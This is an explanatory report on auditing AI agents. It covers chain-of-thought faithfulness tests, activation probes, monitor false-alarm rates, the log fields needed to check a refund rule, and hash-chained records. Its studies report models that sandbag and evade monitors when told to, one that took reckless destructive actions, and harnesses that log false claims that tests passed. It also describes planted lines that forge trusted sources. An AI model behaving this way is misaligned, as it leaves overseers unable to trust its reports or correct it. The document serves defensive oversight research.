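Many models produce a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This text could be better evidence than a later self-report because the model generates it while working on the task and can draw on it when answering. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects what influenced the answer.

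In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that followed a hint acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extended the method to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint only reordered the options. The other five were written statements, which changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint.

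Acknowledgement averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result, but this doesn't establish that its reasoning had become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader criterion, and the provider may have updated the model.

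The scoring method made a large difference. Young also used a classifier that first searched for telltale phrases, then sent the remaining cases to three other language models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the other classifier |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
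| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge checked whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. This probably explains much of the 43-point difference for that hint. A model can mention an influence and still present its answer as the result of independent work. An auditor who receives a faithfulness rate needs to know whether the test counted mentions of the hint or reliance on it.

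The hint with the lowest rate is the most similar to persistent memory because it concerns an earlier conversation. It was a sentence in the prompt rather than a retrieved note, and it accounts for only 650 of the cases. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the lack of any mention of memory in the reasoning text as evidence that no memory affected an action.

Access to the reasoning itself also matters. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged them in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. An auditor who sees only the final answers would miss most of these acknowledgments, and one who receives a provider's summary would see them only if the summary included them.

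Another way to test reasoning text is to change it and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models on sentiment and mathematics tasks. For most general-purpose models, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 depended more on their written steps, which the paper attributes to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. A low rate doesn't prove that the whole text is irrelevant, because removing a sentence may have no effect if another sentence repeats its content or if the question is easy.

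Reasoning text is more useful when it contains an admission than when it doesn't. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that reasoning text can help monitors detect misconduct even if it is an incomplete account of the computation. If the agent's reasoning on Wednesday included "the approval was withdrawn, but the customer is waiting", the auditor would have strong evidence that the agent had received the withdrawal. If the reasoning included no such sentence, that would be weak evidence that the agent had not received it.

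### What the laboratories now conclude

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them, and concluded that their limited control was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the new model had more control over its reasoning text than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to the news outlet Forkast, OpenAI's measure of control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

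When testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. The model also broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, so the decline in monitorability is not itself evidence of worse conduct. OpenAI still monitors chains of thought and calls preserving their usefulness a core research goal, but it says that auditors need other methods as well.

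These results mean that an auditor can't assume that a new model version's reasoning text is as trustworthy as the previous version's. A faithfulness test on the model the retailer used in spring would be weak evidence about the model that replaced it in autumn.

### Reading activations

Activations are the most direct evidence of a model's processing, but researchers need tools to interpret them. One of the simplest is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a set of weights w and a constant b to calculate a score:

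p = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for deceptive examples and towards 0 for honest ones.

A sparse autoencoder learns without such labels. It breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers study when each feature is active and then name it. A natural language autoencoder instead produces a written description of the activations.

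Anthropic used activation monitoring at scale to examine reinforcement-learning transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the model's system card, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". An accompanying page, *Section 4b*, describes an automated process that periodically sampled transcripts, flagged those with activations at the 99th percentile, then grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

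Activations can reveal information that a model's text leaves out. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicated it recognised these actions as transgressive at the time. Such evidence could help auditors assess compliance with a rule about deception or intent in a way that a list of tool calls could not. Anthropic also looked for signs that a model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Anthropic then suppressed those internal representations to study their effect, as Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

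Interventions of this kind are important because an active feature may not influence the action. A feature associated with fraud could become active just because an agent is reading a fraudulent email, even if the agent then reports the email. If suppressing the feature changes what the agent does, the auditor has better evidence that the feature influenced the action.

### Error rates and rare violations

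A tool that flags the top 1% of 100,000 transcripts produces 1,000 flags whether or not any transcript contains misconduct, so the percentile threshold does not measure the tool's error rate. The auditor needs to know how many violations the tool misses and how many harmless actions it flags on cases similar to those under audit.

Even a seemingly accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a probe detects 90% of deceptive actions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 100 of 100,000 actions are deceptive, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 8% of the flagged actions are deceptive. This is acceptable for choosing which transcripts to read, but one flag would be a poor basis for concluding that a violation occurred.

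Those rates are hard to measure for deception because there is usually no independent record of what the model was trying to do. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and label the results, but a probe trained on those lies may perform differently on misleading statements that arise in ordinary work. The retailer's auditor should therefore ask how the developers obtained their labels, as well as how accurate the probe was.

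### Activations and the complete context

Activations don't contain an independent record of events. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that, for a model with known weights, they are a function of the text the model has processed so far. If X is that complete text, Z the activations, θ the weights and Y any fact the auditor wants to establish, then

I(Y; Z | θ) = I(Y; X | θ)

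The weights and the full text together determine the activations, so an auditor who has both in principle gains no further information from seeing them. But an auditor with limited computing power may still find an answer more easily in the activations than in the text. A large number, for example, determines its prime factors, but they can be hard to find. Probes can be useful because they make it easier to find information that the text determines but doesn't state.

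The equality applies to the text the model processed, which may differ from the auditor's record. If the log omits a saved note, activations captured during the run could still contain information about it. After the faulty rollbacks that Zhang and Yang studied, the server's cache still reflected a step that the application had deleted from the transcript. Recomputing activations from that transcript would not reproduce the ones the model used after the rollback.

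*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) addresses a similar problem by recording where each set of activations came from. Some come from the exact text the model received at the point under audit, and others from a prompt that researchers reconstructed from saved fields. If the reconstructed prompt differs from the original, an apparent warning sign may result from that difference. The retailer's log for order 4471 doesn't include Wednesday's working context, so even an auditor with the model's weights could not reliably reproduce the activations behind the €620 payment.

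## What an agent's log has to contain

An auditor can judge the €620 refund only from recorded facts, and most agent logs omit the approvals and times that the retailer's rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues measured the effect of these gaps by checking recorded runs with MonPoly, an existing program that tests event logs against formal rules. They converted each run's tool calls into a list of events for MonPoly to search for violations, so they didn't have to rerun any agents.

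They wrote five general rules, covering deletions, disabled protections, payments, data sent to others, and changes to devices or settings. All five had the same form, given here in the notation of the rule on ended contracts:

G ∀a ( Risky(a) ⇒ O Approved(a) )

An approval has to come before every risky action. In GPT-4o's runs on AgentDojo, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

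None of these runs contained an approval, so the monitor flagged every action of a risky type, regardless of what had happened before it. Searching the tool names for words such as "send" or "delete" would have produced the same verdicts. In two other collections of recorded runs, explicit approvals appeared in only 6 of 483 attack sequences (STAC) and 2 of 571 records (R-Judge). None of the three collections contained real timestamps. With logs like these, the retailer's auditor could only list every refund above €500, whether or not it had been approved.

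### Approvals, times and sources

An approval field stays empty if nobody has a chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone. Users in STAC write more often, but only 3 of its 483 sequences contain an approval before the harmful step. In τ-bench, policies require customer-service agents to get confirmation before changing any data, and Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before such a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. A log of tool calls alone would have missed all of these permissions, which were in ordinary messages because none of the benchmark's 26 tools handles approvals.

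Inferring approvals from tool names is also unreliable. The researchers' program initially treated any tool name containing "ack", as in "acknowledge", as an approval. Because "Slack" also contains "ack", the program counted 595 calls to tools that invite people to Slack or remove them from it as approvals, and each one stopped the rules from raising alerts for the rest of the run. Correcting the error raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

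Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the data, an approval identifier, a session identifier, the state before the action, the state after it, and a "trust domain" that separates trusted sources from untrusted ones. The benchmarks usually contain the tool and the action, and sometimes the object or recipient, but they lack real times, approval and session identifiers, states and trust domains. The researchers argue that recording the missing fields would be easy because the harness has them when it calls a tool. The list has no separate field for an amount or a policy version, so the retailer would have to add both.

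The harness has to fill in the source field, because text can imitate a trusted source. The researchers' check on bank payments, described earlier, treated planted lines as genuine until they restricted it to answers to the agent's own lookups. A similar line made their check on outgoing emails accept 99% of the 203 recipients it had previously flagged, and the same correction stopped this. The correction requires an identifier linking each result to its call. An attacker who can forge the lookup or compromise the tool could still defeat these checks.

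The weak check and the corrected one gave identical results on logs without planted lines. An auditor who tests a monitor only on ordinary runs could therefore conclude that its source information is sound, even though anyone who can email the agent could forge it.

### Five dimensions of an auditable log

Nian and colleagues start from the audit result V = (s, c, ν, r, σ) and work out what evidence each of its five elements requires. They call the resulting requirements the dimensions of auditability:

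| Dimension | What the auditor needs to establish | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary fields kept for each logged action |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context in which it happened | Share of the run's phases in the log; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | Share of policies that the log can decide; delay between a violation and its detection |
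| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone changed the record | Level of protection (none, append-only, hash-chained or signed); time needed to verify it |

Most dimensions need two metrics because logs can fail in different ways. If the retailer's log contained only the words "refund tool called" for each payment, it would cover every refund but omit almost all the details. Likewise, a log that includes nine of ten phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

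An agent's log has to include retries, refusals and approvals. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that drafts an email, has it blocked by a policy check, changes the text and then receives a person's approval. If the log shows only the email that was sent, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the normal procedure or found a way around the block. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) records every rejected operation as well as every accepted one, with a code for the reason.

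Operators decide how high each score must be, and the framework includes no method for choosing these thresholds. A high score in one dimension can't compensate for a low score in another. For example, a digital signature is the strongest integrity protection, but it is little help if the signed entry omits the order number.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues' result on missing fields follows from a short argument. Let F_π be the fields that policy π requires, S_π the steps whose records could supply them, and F̂(s; L) the fields about step s that an auditor can recover from log L. The policy is decidable only if the recovered fields together include all the required ones:

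F_π ⊆ ⋃_{s ∈ S_π} F̂(s; L)

If no relevant entry contains a required field, the inclusion fails and the verdict is "undecidable". Adding more entries that lack the field doesn't change the verdict. For example, if a log records a million refunds but no approval identifiers, an auditor can't use it to decide any rule that requires those identifiers.

The result depends on which fields count as required. The retailer's rule needs an approval only above €500, so the amount alone is enough to decide whether a €300 refund complies. If the retailer listed the approval as a required field for all refunds, the formula would wrongly classify the €300 refund as undecidable. Huang's condition, which compares all the histories that could have produced a log, handles such cases correctly, but a list of fields is much easier to check before an agent goes into service. The retailer could avoid this error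 by using one list for refunds up to €500 and another for larger ones.

Auditors can sometimes recover a missing field afterwards, but only if it left a trace elsewhere. Nian and colleagues tested a method that subtly adjusts the probabilities of the words that each agent in a group generates. An auditor with the right keys can then use the statistical pattern to identify which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all agent names, agent-level attribution fell to 22–24%, compared with 0–4% for other methods. The method can help establish responsibility but can't restore an approval identifier that nobody recorded.

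Recording the field at the time of the action is more reliable and takes little time. Aegis, the gate described earlier, delayed 99% of 1,000 calls by no more than 23.1 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Both sets of results come from the researchers' own tools, and the researchers have not yet shown a complete audit that measures all five dimensions on one system.

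### Records at each transfer of state

An auditor can use a log of actions to determine whether the refund complied, but to learn why the agent paid, the auditor also needs to follow information through the harness. Shah and Kathrotia propose a record for each of the eight transfers described earlier. Many of the record's fields are hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes.

| Transfer | What the harness records | Use in the refund case |
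|---|---|---|
| Observation | Source, hash and labels of each piece of text; the tool call that produced it | Tells an answer from the approval system apart from a customer's email |
| Context assembly | Hashes of rule files, tool definitions and retrieved memories | Identifies the version of the note that the model received |
| Compaction | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped; a link to the full transcript | Reveals that the summary lost the withdrawal |
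| Memory writing | Source text, writer, authority label and result of any verification | Links the note to the manager's message |
| Consolidation | Source entries, authority label, and replaced or revoked entries | Reconstructs the notes as they were before a merge |
| Action | Tool, arguments, time, origin of the inputs, approval and how often it has been used | Connects the payment to an approval |
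| Rollback | Identifiers of the restored copies and the server's cache; effects already carried out | Reveals a repeated payment or leftover cached text |
| Delegation | Task, permissions and labels passed on; the result returned | Shows what the payments agent received |

The labels give each piece of text a trust level and a confidentiality level. They have to survive every rewrite, which is difficult when compaction merges many messages into one summary. If the summary takes the lowest trust level of any message in it, one customer email makes the whole summary untrusted, including the manager's instructions. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

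Every record also links to the records of a transfer's input and output text. An auditor can follow these links backwards from the payment to the note, and then to the message behind it. The harness writes the records because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The agent must not be able to modify them. Independent records address the risk that the operator could modify the harness's records.

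Ordinary code can perform most of the checks, such as comparing the hashes of rule files, searching a summary for the identifiers in the original, or confirming that a rollback restored matching copies. It can't reliably determine whether "4471 is on hold for now" preserves the instruction "Don't refund 4471 after all". The harness has to use a model for that check, and the model's answer could be wrong or influenced by hostile text. Shah and Kathrotia recommend saving the model's prompt and output so that an auditor can review its judgement.

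### A test with 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built the records into a small harness and tested them on 240 multi-step runs. Half the runs had no faults, though they included approved sensitive actions, compactions and rollbacks. The other half each contained one of six types of fault, with 20 runs per type: planted instructions with a forged source, constraints lost in compaction, memories that gained authority, approvals reused after a rollback, rollbacks that left the server's cache in place, and helper agents that exceeded their permissions or used untrusted data.

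| Log | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry-style log had no lasting record of approvals, so its monitor flagged many approved sensitive actions, much like the monitor in the AgentDojo study. The log of tool calls avoided these false alarms but missed most faults because they happened between calls. The model checks caught cases where a paraphrased summary dropped a constraint but kept every identifier that ordinary code could search for.

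Removing groups of fields from the log showed which ones help most to locate a fault. Without the links between pieces of text, the auditor's program identified the faulty step in only 48.3% of faulty runs. The figure was 65.0% without the approval and cache identifiers and 83.3% without the comparisons before and after rewriting.

The high scores partly reflect the test's design, because the same researchers chose both the faults and the fields meant to reveal them. Real failures will include types that nobody planned for. The test also used controlled runs rather than live company systems, and Shah and Kathrotia say the cost and accuracy of model checks on real failures are still unmeasured. The comparison is stronger evidence of what ordinary traces lack, because no analysis of a tool-call log can reveal a constraint that vanished between two calls.

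### The entry that decides the refund

The refund rule itself needs far fewer fields. The table gives a minimal entry for order 4471, with invented identifiers and times, under the two histories that the original log could not distinguish:

| Field | If the approval stood | If the manager withdrew it on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in force | Refund policy, version 4 | The same |
| Action | Refund of €620 on order 4471 | The same |
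| Payment | Wednesday, 14:03:09, reference P-882 | The same |
| Approval | A-207, for order 4471, from a manager's account, Monday, 10:15 | The same |
| Latest decision when the agent paid | Version 1: approved | Version 2: withdrawn on Tuesday, 16:40 |
| Source of that decision | The approval system's answer to lookup 31 | The same |
| Verdict | Complies | Violates |

The fifth row distinguishes the two histories. It follows *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), which gives each decision a version number and records the exact actions it authorises, the effects it forbids and any conditions. The latest version applies. Under this scheme, a forbidden effect counts as a violation even if the agent later reverses it, so the log has to record each payment when it happens. A final account balance would not show a refund that the agent paid on Wednesday and recovered on Thursday.

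The decision has to come from the approval system, because an entry such as "approved: yes", copied from the agent's note, would be the same in both histories. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction with two sample log entries for emails. One names a permission and the server that issued it, which the auditor can look up, while the other cites only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window. Both entries also carry an identifier for matching them with records elsewhere, as the payment reference does in the retailer's case.

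The agent in this example trusted its note, so the harness should make the lookup itself instead of relying on the model to request it. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a study of revocable permissions, points out that a lookup supplies new information, which a model can't get by thinking further about the information it already has.

The manager could still withdraw the approval between the lookup and the payment. The retailer can close this gap with the version check described earlier, which rejects the payment if the decision has changed. If the approval system doesn't respond, the entry should record the failure instead of repeating the last known status, and the harness should hold the payment.

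The entry leaves out the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning, the note and the rest of the working context because none of them affects the verdict under this rule. The auditor needs them only to find out which component was responsible for a violation, or to check a different rule, such as a ban on misleading customers. If the policy allowed only one payment per approval, the entry would also have to include how many times the agent had used A-207.

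The retailer can check whether an entry is sufficient by having a separate program recompute the verdict from it. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* uses this approach. Its independent checker receives the original authorisation, the starting state, the operation definitions and the records, and reconstructs every decision without using the code that first made it. The records contain no private reasoning text.

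### Storage and delay

Transfer records are small because they contain mostly identifiers and hashes, with links to full text held elsewhere. They averaged 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's test, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte, and a million such runs per day about half a terabyte. The median time to write a record was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction, which requires comparing text. Shah and Kathrotia cite about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a separate tool that records agents' actions. These delays are far too short for a user to notice, but a check that calls a model takes much longer.

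Storing full content takes more space. A context of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 kilobytes of English text, so saving it separately at each of a hundred steps would take about 40 megabytes. Much of the text repeats from step to step, so the harness can store each passage once and refer to it by its hash. This method saves less space with screenshots. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand screenshots take hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. The harness can't capture them again later if the website has changed.

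### Sensitive content and retention

A detailed log can harm the people it describes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete audit trail may contain health records, legal advice or financial details, including those of people who never dealt with the agent. Showing it to auditors could breach the privacy rules that the audit is meant to check.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes and keeping any necessary full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. A keyed hash, HMAC(k, x), depends on a secret key k as well as the data x. The key prevents people who don't have it from recovering short or predictable data by guessing. If the log used ordinary hashes, anyone could hash all 10,000 four-digit order numbers and see which one matches. The auditor can still see that two entries concern the same order because their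 keyed hashes are equal. A hash of "€620" doesn't show whether the refund exceeded €500, so the retailer could store the amount itself or add a field recording that it was above the threshold.

Another option is to remove sensitive values before writing the log. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a recording tool that does this while preserving each entry's structure. Removal protects people even if someone later steals the log, but it is permanent. If the software mistakes an order number for a phone number and deletes it, the auditor may be unable to match the refund to its approval.

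Researchers are also looking for ways to check records without revealing them. In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026), software under the user's control condenses the agent's task and proposed call into a list of numbers and encrypts it. An outside service calculates a safety score from the encrypted numbers without the key, and the user's software decrypts the score and decides whether to proceed. The decision applies only to that exact call. The method's accuracy depends on whether the numbers retain the relevant facts, such as which order an approval covered.

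Selective disclosure would let the retailer prove that an authorised manager had approved a refund without naming the manager. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that a whole chain of permissions satisfies a policy without revealing the chain's contents. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats proofs for chains with several issuers as an open research problem, especially when permissions are written in ordinary language. Nian and colleagues likewise list privacy as a limitation and do not establish which privacy protections would leave enough evidence for an audit.

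Retention periods are also hard to set because a memory can outlast the conversation it came from. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping any part of a session that feeds into persistent memory for as long as the memory exists. If the retailer deleted transcripts after 30 days but kept memories for a year, an auditor could find the note about order 4471 but not the message the agent based it on.

Even this period may be too short for an audit. If the agent deleted its note the day after the refund, the retailer could then delete the source message too, months before anyone examined the payment. The source should therefore remain available until the audit period has ended for every action that used the memory. The retailer could limit the personal data it holds by keeping only the relevant message from the conversation.

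### What replay can add

Replay means running all or part of a recorded session again. It can help explain why an agent acted, or show whether a change to its code would have prevented the action. Repeating the same request often produces a different run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that a hosted model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make the model always choose the most probable next token. Servers process requests in batches of different sizes, which changes the order of some calculations and therefore the rounding. A small rounding difference can then change a token and everything after it.

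The model may also have changed since the original run, and its tools return current data. If the retailer reran the agent on Wednesday's refund in June, the approval system would return June's status. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore reports how often a repeated run leads to the same action instead of assuming an exact match. It found that a local model replayed exactly with a fixed random seed and one request at a time. But *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a seed doesn't guarantee identical results even on a local system, so an auditor should test this on the system being audited.

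Many replay tools avoid the problem by saving the responses of the model and its tools. When the replayed code makes a request, *The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks for a recorded request with the same hash and returns the saved response. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for such a replay to be reliable:

- The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as before.
- The code between the recorded responses always behaves the same way given the same state and input.
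- The log contains every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run's state.
- The replay tool checks the position and content of each request before returning a saved response.

Hidden state can violate the third condition. If the harness loaded a note from a database without logging it, the replayed code might load a different note or none. Chawla and Koul note the same exception for their tool, because a step that reads a clock or database may depend on more than its recorded input. *The Log is the Agent* describes a strict replay mode that can detect some of these cases. A component that reads the clock passes normal replay but fails strict replay, which identifies the event where the difference arose.

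The names of replay modes can be misleading. In *NovaFabric* (2026), a recording tool for agents, the "exact" mode checks whether the recorded environment and the seeds for each model call meet the requirements for an exact replay, but it doesn't run anything. Another mode reruns the recorded command with saved responses, and an experimental one changes a response to see what happens next. An auditor who receives a successful replay result should find out which mode the operator used.

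Chawla and Koul combine saved responses with new code. In one of their six test incidents, an agent mistook an order's identifier for the refund amount, so it would have paid €4,471 for order 4471. A developer adds a refund limit, replays the model's original request from the log, and reruns only the refund tool and later steps. In all six incidents, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. Recording added a median of 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per step. The incidents used simulated models, and each recording tests only one set of inputs. The refund tool has to run in a test environment, or the replay could pay the customer again.

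Replaying the original €620 refund with saved responses would reproduce whatever the log contained about the manager's approval, including any errors or omissions, so it could not establish whether the manager had withdrawn that approval. An auditor could add the withdrawal to the context and run the model several times to see whether it still paid. But the agent might then check the approval system, and the log would have no saved answer to return because the agent never made that check in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* notes that such a test needs a rule for handling new requests, and that its result depends partly on the rule the auditor chooses.

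## Why a log needs a second, independent writer

The retailer's harness writes the only log of what its agent did. If the harness doesn't record a refund, the refund will also be missing from a replay of the log and from any audit that relies on the log alone. Signing or tamper-proofing the log protects only what the harness wrote down, although operators often cite these protections in response to this concern.

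### How hash chains and signatures work

The hashes mentioned earlier are short fingerprints computed by a hash function. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same one.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. If the manager had withdrawn the approval for order 4471, the log might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

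| Entry | Text | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:05, customer requests refund on order 4471 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03:07, lookup 31 returns "withdrawn" | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | 14:03:09, refund of €620, reference P-882 | b402 | 19da |

Suppose an employee later changes "withdrawn" to "approved". An auditor who recalculates the chain will get a hash other than b402 for the second entry. If the employee replaces b402 as well, the third entry's hash will no longer match, because it depends on b402. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every hash from the changed entry to the end of the log.

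A computer can rewrite the chain in moments, so the chain is useful only if someone else holds a copy of a later hash, called a checkpoint. If the retailer sends the auditor the final hash every evening, a rewritten chain will end in a different value from the one the auditor received. The checkpoint also exposes removal of the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

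A digital signature shows who approved a particular hash. The signer signs the final hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But if the retailer holds the private key, it can rewrite the log and sign the new version. An outside timestamping service guards against this by signing the hash together with the time, which proves that the log existed in that form by then.

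The hash protects only the fields it covers. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a ledger of agent runs whose hashes cover each entry's writer, number, type, reference and content, but not its time. Database permissions protect the times instead, and adding them to the hash would take a tiny code change. The retailer should include the time in its hash, because its rule depends on whether a withdrawal came before a payment.

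### False records with valid chains

A hash chain protects the integrity of an entry only after the harness has written it. It can't ensure that the log is complete or that its entries are true. If the harness pays a refund without logging it, the remaining entries still form a valid chain, and if it logs something false, that entry still gets a valid hash.

Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding agent, and then modifying Aider to write false records. In 14 runs, it left the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never produced, stating that the agent had rerun the tests and that "every test passes". The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

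They also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and quote a file and line for every judgement. It found no framework that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had no comparable record, and the other three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, in one case with a checksum. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and also found none that qualified. People reviewed other parts of the examination but not this one. The sample includes only frameworks with public source code, so it excludes Claude Code and private systems that companies have built for themselves.

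Logs can also be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with the harness. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but its saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs, GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%), spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of the missing calls because the model sent several at once and 14 because they contained an argument it didn't accept. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two.

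The gaps concealed attempted calls, which can matter to an auditor, but no completed actions, because SWE-agent never carried out the rejected calls. If the retailer's harness worked this way and the model requested three refunds at once, the log would contain only the single request that followed. Each of the SWE-agent records looked complete, and the researchers discovered the gaps only because they had kept a separate record outside SWE-agent.

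### Whether a careful reader would notice

Dai and colleagues also tested how much readers can learn from a log. Five coding harnesses attempted 14 tasks twice each, using Claude Sonnet 5. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software repairs. Three AI models read the logs, along with the output of the failing test and the final code changes. They identified the fault in 74% to 91% of the 140 runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code.

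The readers were much worse at noticing changes to the records. The researchers copied 115 records and made one careful change to each copy, such as removing a message, adding a tool call or marking a failed test as passed. No reader saw an original and its altered copy together.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
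| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude had the best balance between the two rates but still missed about half of the alterations. Gemini flagged more of them, but it also flagged many of the originals. Claude was no better at noticing large alterations than small ones.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked whether Aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude rejected all 14 records containing the invented paragraph when asked about faithfulness, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

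The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent's own words. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and mark which ones rested on something else. The share they marked was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An auditor who uses a model to summarise logs should therefore not rely on it to judge which parts have independent support.

### Why the agent's own log can't support a claim

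Zhao uses a simple model of an audit to prove that better reading can't solve the problem. In the model, the agent and the team that runs it are the audited party, which writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that didn't happen. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those records. If the independent writer records an approval from someone's signed-in account, Zhao assumes that the account holder gave it.

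A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Zhao's "same records" lemma states that if two possible histories leave the same records but the claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undecidable" from those records. The lemma extends Huang's condition for exact verdicts to claims about many actions.

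The first of the three conditions Zhao derives from the lemma is coverage. Suppose the retailer claims that every refund above €500 in March had a valid approval, and the auditor has only the agent's log. For any history in which the claim is true, there is another with one extra, unapproved refund the harness didn't log. Both histories produce the same log, so no sound rule can support the claim from that log alone. The auditor needs a record that the extra refund would have changed, such as the payment provider's list of transfers.

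The second condition is that the independent records link each approval to the details that matter. Zhao's email policy requires approval of the recipient and the exact attachment, and the refund policy requires approval of a particular order and amount. If the approval system recorded only "manager approved a refund", its entry would be the same whether the manager had approved €62 or €620. A person can still approve several actions at once if the approval lists them. Zhao prefers this to confirming every action separately, which may encourage people to approve without thinking.

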